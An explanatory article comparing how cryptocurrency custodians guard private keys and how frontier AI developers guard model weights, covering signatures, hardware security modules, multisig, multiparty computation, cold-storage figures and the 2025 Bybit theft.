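# Security at Cryptocurrency Custodians and Frontier AI Developers Compared

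## Private keys, model weights and what security maturity means

A cryptocurrency custodian is a firm that holds private keys for other people. A private key is a secret number, and whoever can use it can move the coins it controls. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its central secret is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's abilities. A thief can copy either secret without removing the original.

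Cryptocurrency custodians have more experience of theft than AI developers do. In October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, a record according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). Custody is therefore an obvious place to look for lessons about guarding model weights, but private keys and weights behave differently in use and after a theft, and outsiders see only part of how any firm protects them.

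### Private keys and signatures

Coins are entries in a public ledger, the blockchain, of which thousands of computers may keep copies. A wallet holds keys rather than the coins themselves. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, shows balances and signs transactions. Each private key has a matching public key, which anyone may see. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the private key to a password and the public key to an email address.

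The comparison is fair, except that the owner doesn't send the private key anywhere. The owner uses it to compute a signature, which other computers can check without learning the key. Bitcoin and Ethereum both support the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm for this.

The private key is a whole number *d*, smaller than a fixed limit *n* of about 2^256. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is an agreed point on a curve and *dG* means adding *G* to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *d* from *Q* with an ordinary computer. To sign a transaction, the wallet hashes it to a number *z*, picks a fresh secret number *k*, sets *r* to the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*, and computes *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, with all the arithmetic modulo *n*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone can verify it by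 computing (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, which equals *kG* for a genuine signature, and checking that the result's horizontal coordinate is *r*.

Each signature is valid for only one transaction, because changing the recipient or the amount changes *z* and makes the check fail. A thief therefore needs a new signature for each transfer. The check also does not test who requested the transfer or why, so the network cannot distinguish a signature that a thief makes with a stolen key from one that the custodian's own equipment makes on the thief's instructions. Joshua Chu, a Hong Kong lawyer quoted by The Straits Times, suggested that Binance's attackers may have "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money" and never held the key. That system is a signing service, which receives transfer requests inside a firm and returns valid signatures.

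After signing a transaction, the wallet sends it to computers on the network, which check the signature and queue the transaction until one of them publishes it in a block. Each block contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the block before it. Altering an old transfer would change its block's fingerprint and break the link to every later block, so the other computers would reject the altered version. Very recent blocks can still be dropped, because two computers sometimes publish at once and the network keeps only one of the results. After that, a transfer is normally final, and no bank can reverse it. Users can in principle agree to adopt software that undoes a theft, as most of Ethereum's did in 2016 after the theft from an investment fund called The DAO, but a custodian cannot rely on that.

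An owner who loses the only copy of a key permanently loses the coins, so custodians keep backups, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The owner of an ordinary address cannot reset a leaked key like a password. The only remedy is to move the coins to an address with a new key before the thief takes them.

One large exception is tokens that a company issues and can freeze. These are mainly stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, such as Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. The Straits Times reported that issuers froze roughly half of what the thieves took from Binance. Freezing makes the coins hard to turn into cash, though it does not return them. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, and the analytics firm TRM Labs estimated that about $2.4 billion of the stolen Binance funds was in those two currencies and beyond reach.

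How quickly an issuer acts is partly its own choice. American Banker reported that Circle's stated policy is to freeze tokens only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, though Circle was among the issuers that had frozen Binance coins within a day of the theft. Tether has acted more freely, and in 2026 it announced that it had helped the US government freeze $344 million across two wallets. According to a US Senate Banking Committee fact sheet, the GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, requires issuers to keep the technical ability to freeze and destroy tokens so that they can obey lawful orders. The law leaves much open about who decides to use that ability in the first twenty minutes, which is how long most of the Binance theft took.

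Because transfers can't be reversed, custodians protect themselves mainly by keeping some keys offline. A hot wallet has an online signing system and can pay out automatically. Cold storage keeps the key offline, on a device or even a piece of paper, so a transfer needs a separate and usually manual procedure. SEC staff describe cold storage as generally safer from cyberthreats but less convenient. An exchange whose customers withdraw at all hours needs some coins in hot wallets, but it can choose how many.

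### Model weights

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result into the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. No one writes the weights by hand or could reconstruct them from memory.

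The size of a model's weights is the number of weights times the storage each one takes, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. The US research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report on protecting weights supplies much of the vocabulary used below, assumed that frontier models already reached terabytes and would grow substantially. A private key is usually 32 bytes, so even one terabyte is about thirty billion times as much data. A thief can photograph a key or read it out over the telephone, but has to transfer weights through a cable or carry them off on a drive. RAND counted this as an advantage for the defender, because unauthorised copying on that scale is easier to notice or prevent.

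Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training effort at almost none of the cost. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those are 2024 figures for models of that time, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using it is the reason to steal one. A thief can use a stolen private key with a laptop, whereas using stolen weights takes suitable computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

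Model weights are hard to defend mainly because they must be loaded into memory before the model can be used. AI chips read the weights from their own fast memory, since fetching them from a disk for each request would be far too slow. A single chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so one copy of a terabyte-sized model occupies several chips. A company with many customers runs many copies at once, all reachable from the internet through layers of other software. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and expect it to work at any hour.

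RAND considered five environments where model weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. An exchange can keep most of its coins offline and only a working balance in a hot wallet, but I know of no equivalent for weights.

 A tenth of a model cannot answer a tenth of the questions, so whatever a developer offers to customers is online in full.

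Stolen weights also cannot be recalled. No issuer can freeze them, and the thief can make more copies. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had permanently leaked by 2024.

AI developers have other secrets, most importantly the techniques that make training work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that these techniques are harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak in a brief chat. Weights can be kept on a limited set of guarded servers, which makes them more like private keys, so the comparison with custodians covers only weights.

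### Four kinds of firm

News reports about "crypto security" or "tech security" often run together firms that hold quite different things.

| Kind of firm | Examples | What it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange | Binance, Bybit, Bitget | Customers' private keys, alongside a trading business that pays out around the clock |
| Specialist custodian | BitGo, Anchorage Digital | Clients' private keys, with safekeeping as a main line of business |
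| Wallet-software supplier | Fireblocks, Trust Wallet | The code with which other people keep keys and sign |
| AI developer | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Model weights |

SEC staff class both exchanges and dedicated custody providers as third-party custodians, which is right for a customer asking who controls the keys. The difference matters for security, because an exchange has to pay out quickly, while a firm that mostly stores coins can take longer. A custodian doesn't have to be a large organisation. BitGo, for example, has over $100 billion in digital assets on its platform and had 566 employees in 2026.

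Wallet-software suppliers are the easiest to misclassify. Trust Wallet, which reported more than 220 million users in 2026, leaves users to keep their own keys, so it has no store of customer keys for a thief to steal. A fault in its software could still cause them to lose their coins. The categories describe roles, and one company can have several. Binance acquired Trust Wallet, for example, and BitGo sells both wallet technology and custody.

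### Security maturity

Security maturity describes how complete a firm's controls are, how consistently the firm applies them, and how well they have withstood tests against a specified attacker. An outsider can assess it by asking which controls exist, who has checked them, and which attacker they are meant to stop.

Most public discussion focuses on controls. The SEC bulletin, for instance, suggests that investors ask a custodian where it stores assets, who has access to the keys, whether it subcontracts storage and how much it relies on hot wallets. These are sensible questions, but the answers come from the custodian. Apart from advice to find out how the firm is regulated, the list includes little about who has checked those answers and nothing about what sort of attacker the firm has planned for.

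That omission matters because a control's strength depends on the attacker. RAND argues that heavy spending to keep malicious code away from model weights does not make up for staff who take bribes or an unsecured door, since each is a separate path to the weights.

Bybit stored its keys well but did not adequately protect its process for approving transfers. In February 2025 it lost coins worth about $1.4 billion, which its chief executive, Ben Zhou, confirmed came from an offline wallet (McGrath, 2025, *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history*). Keeping keys offline, known as cold storage, is widely recommended because it stops people from reaching them over a network. But the attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, got Bybit's own signers to approve the transfer, so it made little difference where the keys were.

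RAND's scale for judging which attackers a firm can stop has two parts. Operational capacity (OC) grades the attacking operation. OC1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000; OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000; OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with far less money and far better access; OC4 is 100 people with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state; OC5 is 1,000 people with years, up to $1 billion and expertise ahead of anything public. Security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade the defence, and each level should withstand the OC class of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same attacker classes in 2026. The classes describe operations rather than actors, so a state's hackers can run a low-budget OC2 operation, and a culprit's nationality does not determine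 the class. RAND wrote the scale for AI developers and did not offer it as a complete standard, so applying it to an exchange takes judgement. The attacker classes carry over more easily than the lists of defences.

### Three grades of evidence

Outsiders can inspect very little of this directly, so it matters where a claim comes from. The most common evidence is a firm's own statements, such as policies, security pages and filings. These are often the only source for what happens inside, but the firm has an interest in looking good. It also has legitimate reasons to leave things out, so a control it never mentions may well exist. RAND accepts that AI developers hold security information they cannot responsibly publish.

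An outside check by an auditor, a regulator or a hired team of testers deserves more weight than the firm's own claims. How much more depends on what the checkers were allowed to see, when they looked, and whether they tried to break in or only read the documents. If a firm passes a test against an OC2 attacker, that is not evidence that it could stop an OC4 attacker.

The facts an intrusion reveals are the hardest to dispute, but they come mixed with the victim's account of itself. Anyone can see on the blockchain when coins left Binance's wallets and where they went next, but the public depends mostly on Binance to learn how the attackers got in. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the company's incident report named a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. Binance had at first suspected a single compromised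 laptop and then found further points of breach. The ledger records and the incident report therefore deserve different degrees of trust. An intrusion also tests only the controls the attackers encounter.

Theft is easier to detect at a cryptocurrency custodian than at an AI developer. Stealing coins requires a transfer on a public ledger, where the owner and several analytics firms will probably see it within hours, whereas copying weights leaves no public record. RAND warned that publicly known attacks are only a subset of real ones, and that most campaigns by advanced, persistent attackers run for years before anyone discovers them. Coins still at their addresses are therefore decent evidence that nobody has robbed an exchange, but the absence of a reported theft is much weaker evidence that nobody has copied an AI developer's weights.

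## How custodians store and split keys

A private key can be leaked or lost at any time from when a custodian creates it until the last coins leave its address. Large custodians have a separate procedure for each stage of the key's life, and most try to ensure that no person or machine can use a key alone.

### From creation to retirement

Nobody can guess a private key picked at random from the whole range of about 2^256 numbers. Weak randomness is hard to spot afterwards, because a badly chosen key looks like any other. In 2022 some versions of Trust Wallet's browser extension used a random number generator with only about four billion possible starting points, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

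For keys that will control large sums, custodians usually hold a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in a closed room with several staff and often an outside witness. A typical ceremony starts with a device that has never been connected to a network. The staff check that its software matches a known fingerprint, and the device then generates the key and displays only the public half. They make backups, often split among several people, and seal each one in a numbered bag that shows any attempt to open it. Before customers' coins arrive, they restore the key from the backups and sign a trial transaction, because they might otherwise discover a faulty backup only after losing the original. Finally, they wipe or destroy any equipment they no longer need, and everyone present signs the log.

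The ceremony is meant to ensure that nobody is ever alone with the key and that several people can later testify to this. Some organisations let the public watch. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, streams its ceremonies for the master key of the domain name system. Custodians generally hold their ceremonies in private, so customers have to trust the custodian or its auditor.

A large exchange needs millions of addresses, too many to hold a ceremony for each. Wallets therefore usually derive many keys from one master secret, called a seed, using a fixed formula. One backup of the seed covers every address, but a thief who copies the seed also gets every key. The backup needs the same protection as the original and must be kept in a different building so that one fire cannot destroy both.

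Using a key can also expose it. Each signature needs a fresh secret number *k*, and two signatures made with the same key and the same *k* reveal the key. Since *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* for each signature, an observer can subtract one equation from the other to get *k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂), then compute the key, *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*. The other values are all public. In 2013, thieves emptied some Bitcoin wallets on Android phones this way after a faulty random number generator repeated values. Storing the keys more securely would not have helped, because the thieves needed only the public ledger.

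Custodians replace keys when a device wears out, when someone with access leaves, or when they suspect a leak. For an ordinary address, the custodian creates a new key and moves the coins. Customers may keep sending coins to an address they saved years ago, so the custodian may have to guard the old key for as long as anyone might still use its address.

### What a hardware security module guarantees

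A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and is built not to release it. A program sends the HSM data to sign, and the HSM returns a signature. Someone who breaks into the program's computer can't copy the key from it because the key was never there.

The usual benchmark is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that defines four security levels for cryptographic equipment. Accredited laboratories test each product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart certify the results.

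| Level | Physical protection | Control over operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts; software on a normal computer can qualify | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | The operator proves a role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover | The operator proves an individual identity |
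| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | The operator proves an individual identity in more than one way |

Level 3 also requires keys to enter and leave the device encrypted, through a protected channel, or in separate parts. "Never leaves the HSM" therefore tends to mean that the key never leaves unencrypted. Many HSMs allow administrators to copy a key to a second HSM as a backup, and an administrator could misuse this ability. A certificate covers specific hardware and software versions in a specific configuration, so it is not evidence of how a custodian set up the device.

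The standard also doesn't cover whether a request should be signed. An HSM typically receives only the hash *z*, which doesn't reveal the recipient or the amount. It signs any request that comes with valid credentials. An attacker who controls the program that holds those credentials can get as many signatures as the program could, whether the device is Level 2 or Level 4.

Some HSMs can run the custodian's own code inside the enclosure. The device can then read the whole transaction and reject it if it breaks a rule, for example by sending funds to an address that isn't on an approved list. This is an improvement, but it makes the people who can change the code or the list as important to security as the people who can reach the key.

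### Shamir secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among *n* people so that any *m* of them can recover it, but any *m* − 1 learn nothing. Custodians use this method mostly for backups.

If any two of three shares should be enough to recover the secret, the method hides it in a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The person dividing the secret picks a random slope, say 15, and hands out points on the line *f*(*x*) = 42 + 15*x*. The three shares are *f*(1) = 57, *f*(2) = 72 and *f*(3) = 87. Any two people can use their points to work out the line and its value at zero, which is the secret. The first and third people would find a slope of (87 − 57)/2 = 15 and a secret of 57 − 15 = 42. Someone with only the share 57 learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the 97 possible secrets there is exactly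 one slope that gives 57. To require three people, the method uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree. Real systems use a modulus around the size of the key.

The weakness is that the whole key exists on the machine that splits it and later on the machine that reassembles it. Malware on either machine can steal the key, and the thief then doesn't need two of the three shares. That risk is tolerable for a backup that staff open once in ten years in a guarded room, but the method would be a poor way to approve daily withdrawals.

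The blockchain does not record whether a key was split. A key reconstructed from three shares produces the same signature as a key that one person kept whole, so only the custodian knows its rule for splitting keys and whether staff followed it.

### Multisignature wallets

A multisignature (multisig) wallet has several complete keys, and the blockchain requires signatures from at least *m* of them. In a two-of-three wallet, three people or devices each generate a key and share only the public half. The wallet's address incorporates the three public keys and the two-signature requirement. To spend, one person prepares a transaction, two of the three sign it separately, and the network rejects it unless both signatures are valid. No single key can move the coins, so a thief could not steal them at any point by compromising only one machine.

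Bitcoin supports this directly. The address is normally a hash of the rule, so outsiders can't read the rule until the owner first spends from the address, when the transaction has to reveal it. From then on anyone can see how many keys the wallet has and which of them signed. (Newer types of Bitcoin address can hide much of this.)

An ordinary Ethereum address accepts only one signature, so multisig on Ethereum needs a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds the coins and checks the signatures. Anyone can look up the contract's owners and threshold as soon as it is created. The owners can usually replace a signer without changing the contract's address, whereas on Bitcoin they would have to move the coins to a new address.

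That flexibility creates risks. If enough signers approve the wrong transaction, it can change the contract's own rules. The code can also fail even when every key is safe. In November 2017 a user disabled code shared by many multisig wallets from the software company Parity, locking up more than 500,000 ether.

### Multiparty computation

With multiparty computation (MPC), several machines hold shares of one key and sign jointly without ever assembling it. The result is an ordinary blockchain signature from an ordinary address, which is useful to a custodian that supports many currencies, because some have different rules for multisig and others don't support it.

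The standard signature on Bitcoin and Ethereum is awkward to compute jointly because it requires dividing by one secret and multiplying by another. Yehuda Lindell, a cryptographer who later worked on Coinbase's system, published a well-known solution for two parties in 2017. In outline, the two machines, A and B, sign as follows.

1. A picks a secret number *d*₁ and B picks *d*₂. The private key is the product *d* = *d*₁*d*₂, which neither machine computes.
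2. A sends B the point *d*₁*G*, and B sends A the point *d*₂*G*. Each multiplies what it receives by its own secret, and both arrive at the public key *Q* = *d*₁*d*₂*G*.
3. A also sends B an encrypted copy of *d*₁. The encryption, called Paillier, lets B add to the hidden number and multiply it by numbers B knows, without being able to read it.
4. To sign a transaction with hash *z*, the machines pick fresh secrets *k*₁ and *k*₂ and combine them as in step 2 to get the point *k*₁*k*₂*G*. Its horizontal coordinate is *r*.
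5. Working on the encrypted number, B computes (*z* + *rd*₂*d*₁)/*k*₂ and sends the result, still encrypted and with some random padding, to A.
6. A decrypts it and divides by *k*₁, which gives *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/(*k*₁*k*₂), exactly what one machine with the whole key would have produced.

In a practical protocol, each side also proves at most steps that it is following the rules, and these proofs account for much of the difficulty. Other protocols extend the idea to more machines and to thresholds such as three out of five.

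The machines can also refresh their shares. If A multiplies its share by a random number and B divides its share by the same number, the product of the shares is still the key, so the address stays the same and no coins have to move. A thief who copied A's share in March and B's share in June, with a refresh in between, could not multiply them to get the key. Neither multisig nor a single key in an HSM offers a close equivalent.

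The drawback of MPC is that customers have to take the custodian's word that a wallet needs three machines to sign, whereas they can check on the blockchain that a Bitcoin multisignature wallet needs three signatures. Requiring three machines also helps only if they are independent. If one administrator can log in to all three, or if all three accept whatever a single approval server sends them, a thief needs to compromise only that administrator or server.

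| Method | Where the whole key exists | Who can see the signing rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One key in an HSM | In the HSM and in any backup | The custodian |
| Shamir secret sharing | On the machine that divides it and the machine that reassembles it | The custodian |
| Multisig | Each key exists whole on its own device, but one key is not enough | Anyone, though on Bitcoin usually only after the first payment |
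| MPC | Nowhere, unless someone reassembles it from backups | The custodian |

MPC could also make a future change of keys harder. A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones, so Bitcoin's developers are considering new kinds of signature. Coinbase has set out what it would need from such a change, and Ivezic (2026) argues in *Coinbase's Bitcoin Post-Quantum Requirements* that support for MPC custody is the hardest of these requirements to meet. The six steps above work because the signature is made of additions and multiplications, which can be done on shares of the key. Some of the proposed replacements rely on hash functions, which lack that structure. Ordinary multisig would adapt more easily, since each signer would only need a new kind of key.

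### How Coinbase and BitGo combine these methods

Coinbase is the better documented of the two, partly because other companies have to describe its service to their own investors. The Grayscale Bitcoin Trust said in its annual report for 2023 that Coinbase kept the trust's private keys in a segregated "Vault Balance" in offline storage. In at least one such arrangement, Coinbase stores shards of the keys in secure vaults in several parts of the world. A client with a Vault Balance can also have a settlement balance for trading, which may be in hot wallets shared with other customers. Some of a client's coins may therefore be online even when the custodian offers cold storage.

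Coinbase goes further in its own description, *Coinbase: The Standard in Crypto Custody*. It says that full private keys are never in storage, nor on any one machine during signing, and that it writes all its security-critical software itself. It also says it was the first custodian to deploy "CDS". In military computing, CDS means cross-domain solution, equipment that passes tightly restricted data between networks that are otherwise unconnected. If Coinbase means the same thing, this would help explain how key shares can be offline and still take part in a computation that requires messages, but "offline" would then allow a tightly restricted connection. These are marketing claims, and an outsider cannot check most of them.

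Coinbase published its MPC library in March 2025, a month after the Bybit theft (Roberts, 2025, in Fortune), so outsiders can check the code for the mathematics. It had already paid the German security firm Cure53 to examine the library. *Audit-Report Coinbase cb-mpc Library Crypto 12.2024* (Heiderich, Kobeissi and Bleichenbacher, 2025) describes 25 days of work by three reviewers with full access to the source code. The reviewers praised the documentation and raised nine issues, two of which they classed as vulnerabilities.

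Both vulnerabilities were in the function that refreshes key shares. The more serious one was a missing check, required by Coinbase's own specification, on the curve points that the machines send one another. On some curves, a dishonest participant can send a point from a small subgroup (a short cycle of points) and learn something about another machine's share from the replies. Bitcoin's curve has no small subgroups, so this attack mainly concerns currencies that use other curves, such as Solana. The second vulnerability was a missing check that all participants were using the same public key and session. The reviewers thought this acceptable inside Coinbase, where other systems ensured agreement, but risky for anyone else who adopted the code.

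They also found missing checks in key generation for Paillier, the encryption scheme used in step 3 above. By 6 January 2025 Cure53 had verified that Coinbase had fixed all the outstanding security issues. This is good evidence about the library, and better than most custodians publish. But the reviewers looked at code, so a customer can't learn from their findings how many machines hold shares of a given key, who administers those machines or who can request signatures from them.

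BitGo relies more on multisig. Its January 2026 prospectus describes wallets based on both multisig and MPC, and a custody service that uses cold storage (BitGo, 2026). The prospectus deserves more weight than a sales page because it was written for investors, with legal liability for false statements. BitGo's multisig wallets traditionally have three keys, any two of which can sign. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that BitGo keeps one key offline to initiate transactions and a second in an HSM to verify them. Neither a hacker who gains control of the HSM's requests over the network nor a dishonest employee who gets into the vault can obtain both signatures that way. BitGo's chief executive, Mike Belshe, has said that the company also splits keys into shards, in addition to using multisig.

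### How much is in cold storage

Exchanges often summarise these arrangements in one number, the share of customers' coins in cold storage. Several published new figures or faced questions about them after the Binance theft.

On 4 November 2026, Coinbase said in a blog post that more than 99% of customer assets were in cold storage. *Coinbase稱逾99%客戶資產存冷錢包 幣安駭案後強調未受波及* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, summarised the post and gave figures for three exchanges in South Korea, where the legal minimum is 80%. These figures came from data that the country's Financial Supervisory Service gave to a member of parliament. At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *92.80% of Identified Exchange Bitcoin (BTC) Reserves Are Held in Cold Wallets* reported an estimate for exchanges as a whole but did not name the firm that compiled it.

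| Holdings | Share in cold storage | Date in 2026 | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coinbase, customer assets | More than 99% | 4 November | The company |
| Upbit | 99.17% | End of September | Regulator's data |
| Bithumb | 94.76% | End of September | Regulator's data |
| Coinone | 85% | End of September | Regulator's data |
| Identified exchange bitcoin | 92.80% | 30 November | Outside estimate |
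| Identified exchange ether | 94.20% | 30 November | Outside estimate |

The estimate for both currencies was about 36% at the beginning of 2020, so exchanges appear to have moved a long way towards offline storage. The current level is less certain than the two decimal places suggest. EconoTimes reported that Upbit's hot wallets held 77,000 bitcoin, worth about $4.6 billion at the late-November price of roughly $60,000. If that were 0.83% of Upbit's holdings, the share kept online according to the regulator's data, Upbit would hold about $560 billion, nearly three times the value of all identified bitcoin on all exchanges combined.

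The two figures can't both be right unless Upbit changed its practice drastically in two months. An outside analyst generally has to infer from an address's behaviour whether its key is offline, and a cold wallet that pays out often can look hot. The regulator had better access, so the outside estimate is more likely to be wrong, although the exchanges may have supplied the regulator's figures. Counting Upbit's 77,000 coins as cold would raise the cold share for all exchanges from 92.8% to about 95.2%.

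### Percentages and dollar caps

An exchange that keeps a high percentage of its customers' coins in cold storage can still have a lot of money online. An exchange with $100 billion in customers' coins and 98% in cold storage has $2 billion in hot wallets. A smaller exchange with $1 billion and only 85% in cold storage has $150 million online, less than a tenth as much. By EconoTimes' figures, all exchanges together had 213,000 bitcoin in hot wallets. At $60,000 each, that is nearly $13 billion, about twice what the thieves took from Binance in all currencies.

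The percentage also stays the same when the price of bitcoin doubles, even though the value at risk has doubled and the exchange's defences may not have changed. It doesn't reflect how easily someone can get a transfer approved, which was Bybit's weakness.

An exchange can instead set a dollar cap, keeping no more online than it could repay customers from its own capital and insurance. This at least ties the cap to the harm a theft would cause, which a percentage does not. BitGo reported up to $250 million of insurance for coins in its custody service, against about $104 billion on its platform. The platform total includes wallets whose keys clients hold themselves, so the two figures don't match exactly, but the insurance alone would still pay for only a small fraction of a total loss.

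Exchanges have practical reasons for keeping large balances online. Many customers want their coins the day they request them, especially when prices are falling. Late payments can start a rumour that an exchange has no money, which leads more customers to withdraw. An exchange also needs a separate balance for each currency, because it can't pay out bitcoin with spare ether. According to 品傳媒, Coinbase adjusts its hot wallets to match demand for deposits and withdrawals, and has a control that can halt signing.

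An exchange needs a hot wallet balance roughly equal to its fastest net outflow multiplied by the time it takes to refill from cold storage. If customers can withdraw $150 million an hour more than they deposit, and a refill takes eight hours, the exchange needs $1.2 billion in hot wallets. With a two-hour refill, it needs $300 million. An exchange that wants a low cap on its hot wallets therefore has to speed up transfers out of cold storage or make some customers wait.

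Coinbase appears to want faster cold storage. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, the company had moved to a new generation of its MPC cold storage, which lets customers complete transactions faster. Faster cold storage allows a smaller hot balance, but it also gives staff less time to notice a bad transfer. Automatic refills can similarly undermine a cap on the hot balance. A thief who can request both withdrawals and refills can empty a $300 million hot wallet, wait for it to refill and empty it again, so the cap limits the loss only if someone independent has to approve each refill.

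## How custodians approve transfers, and how Bybit's approval failed

Exchanges routinely refill their hot wallets from cold storage. Bybit was doing this on 21 February 2025 when it lost about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens. Three of its executives had approved the transfer with hardware devices and a multisig wallet without knowing what they were signing.

### The path of a cold-wallet transfer

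Custodians differ in the details, but a transfer out of a cold wallet usually goes through six steps. Each step depends on assumptions about what came before it.

| Step | What happens | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | An employee or a program asks to move an amount to an address | The login belongs to the person using it |
| Policy check | Software compares the amount, the time and the requester with the custodian's rules | The request is genuine and describes the transfer that people will later sign |
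| Approved-address list | Software confirms that the destination is a known address | Nobody has altered the list or the request |
| Display | A wallet interface builds the transaction and shows it to the signers | The request passed the earlier checks and has not changed since |
| Signatures | Each signer approves on a device that holds a key | The data that reached the device matches what the interface showed |
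| Broadcast | Someone sends the signed transaction to the network, which checks the signatures | The signers understood what they approved |

When an employee asks to move 10,000 ether to the exchange's hot wallet, policy software checks the destination address, signers review the transfer on a web page, their devices sign a hash, and the network verifies the signatures. These steps all apply to the same transfer only if the software connecting them carries the details over correctly. An attacker who swaps the transaction after the address check avoids that check, and the network still accepts the swapped transaction because the signatures are genuine.

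The signers are the last people who could notice a bad transfer, so it matters what they can see. Each typically has a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that holds a private key and signs with it internally. For a simple bitcoin payment, the screen can show the amount and the recipient. But an Ethereum transaction can call any function of any smart contract, and the device often has no description of what that function does. It may then show only a hash or a long string of digits. Approving a transaction when the device doesn't show its real effect in readable form is called blind signing.

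A careful signer can work around this. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits blockchain software, describes how. The signer checks the raw data on the main computer, confirms that the hash there matches the one on the hardware wallet, and then decodes the transaction on a second computer to see whether it does what it should. This takes several minutes, which is long for someone buying a token but reasonable for an exchange moving a large sum out of its vault. The firm thought that few people, if any, did it routinely.

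### From an engineer's laptop to Bybit's signers

Bybit kept the ether in a multisig wallet from Safe{Wallet}, a free and widely used product. Safe, which supplies the product, also runs the website where signers view and approve transactions. Bybit's wallet required three of six possible signatures, according to the security firm Cyfrin. Most of what outsiders know about the theft comes from two investigations, one by Sygnia, an Israeli firm Bybit hired, and one by Safe with Google's security firm Mandiant.

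On 4 February 2025, an engineer at Safe downloaded a software project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, which infected the engineer's Mac. A stranger had probably persuaded the engineer to download it. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the engineer was one of very few people at Safe with higher access to its systems.

Safe served its website from Amazon's cloud, where staff had to confirm their identity with a second factor every 12 hours. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that the intruders tried and failed to register their own second factor. They got in by stealing the engineer's session tokens, temporary credentials that keep a user logged in. They also worked during the engineer's normal hours, which helped them avoid detection, according to the Wilson Center's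 *The Bybit Heist*.

Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* reports that the intruders were inside Safe's cloud account from 5 to 17 February. On 19 February they altered a script in Safe's web interface. The new version checked which wallet was in use and behaved normally for all but two, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing odd. One of the two wallets was Bybit's, and Sygnia thought the attackers probably controlled the other (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025).

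Two days later, Bybit's executives set out to refill a hot wallet. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed at home in Singapore, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. He was the last of the three signers. In a livestream about two hours after the theft, summarised by the security firm CertiK, he said he had checked the web address and the destination shown on the page before signing, and that both had seemed right. He admitted that he "didn't check fully" what his hardware wallet displayed.

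The page showed the refill, but the altered script had sent the hardware wallets a different message. A Safe wallet consists of two smart contracts. One holds the coins and stores the address of the other, which contains the rules, including the requirement for three signatures. The substituted message made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's authority, an operation called a delegate call, and that code changed the stored address. From then on the wallet took its rules from a contract the attackers had written, and they no longer needed Bybit's signatures.

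The message that the executives signed moved no coins. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) traced it on the public ledger and found that it carried a value of zero. A limit on transfer size would therefore not have blocked it, and the thieves could take everything in the wallet rather than the amount of one refill. They took 401,347 ether and some other tokens. Estimates of the total value range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

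Two minutes after the takeover, the attackers put clean files back on Safe's website. Investigators could reconstruct the altered script because copies survived in the signers' browsers and in public web archives. Zhou learned of the theft from his chief financial officer about thirty minutes after signing.

### What investigators found untouched

Sygnia found the altered script on every computer the signers had used for the transaction, but no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own infrastructure. A second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusion, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe said its smart contracts and source code were also unaffected, since the intruders had changed only the files its website delivered. The thieves did not need to steal a private key, and neither company reported one stolen.

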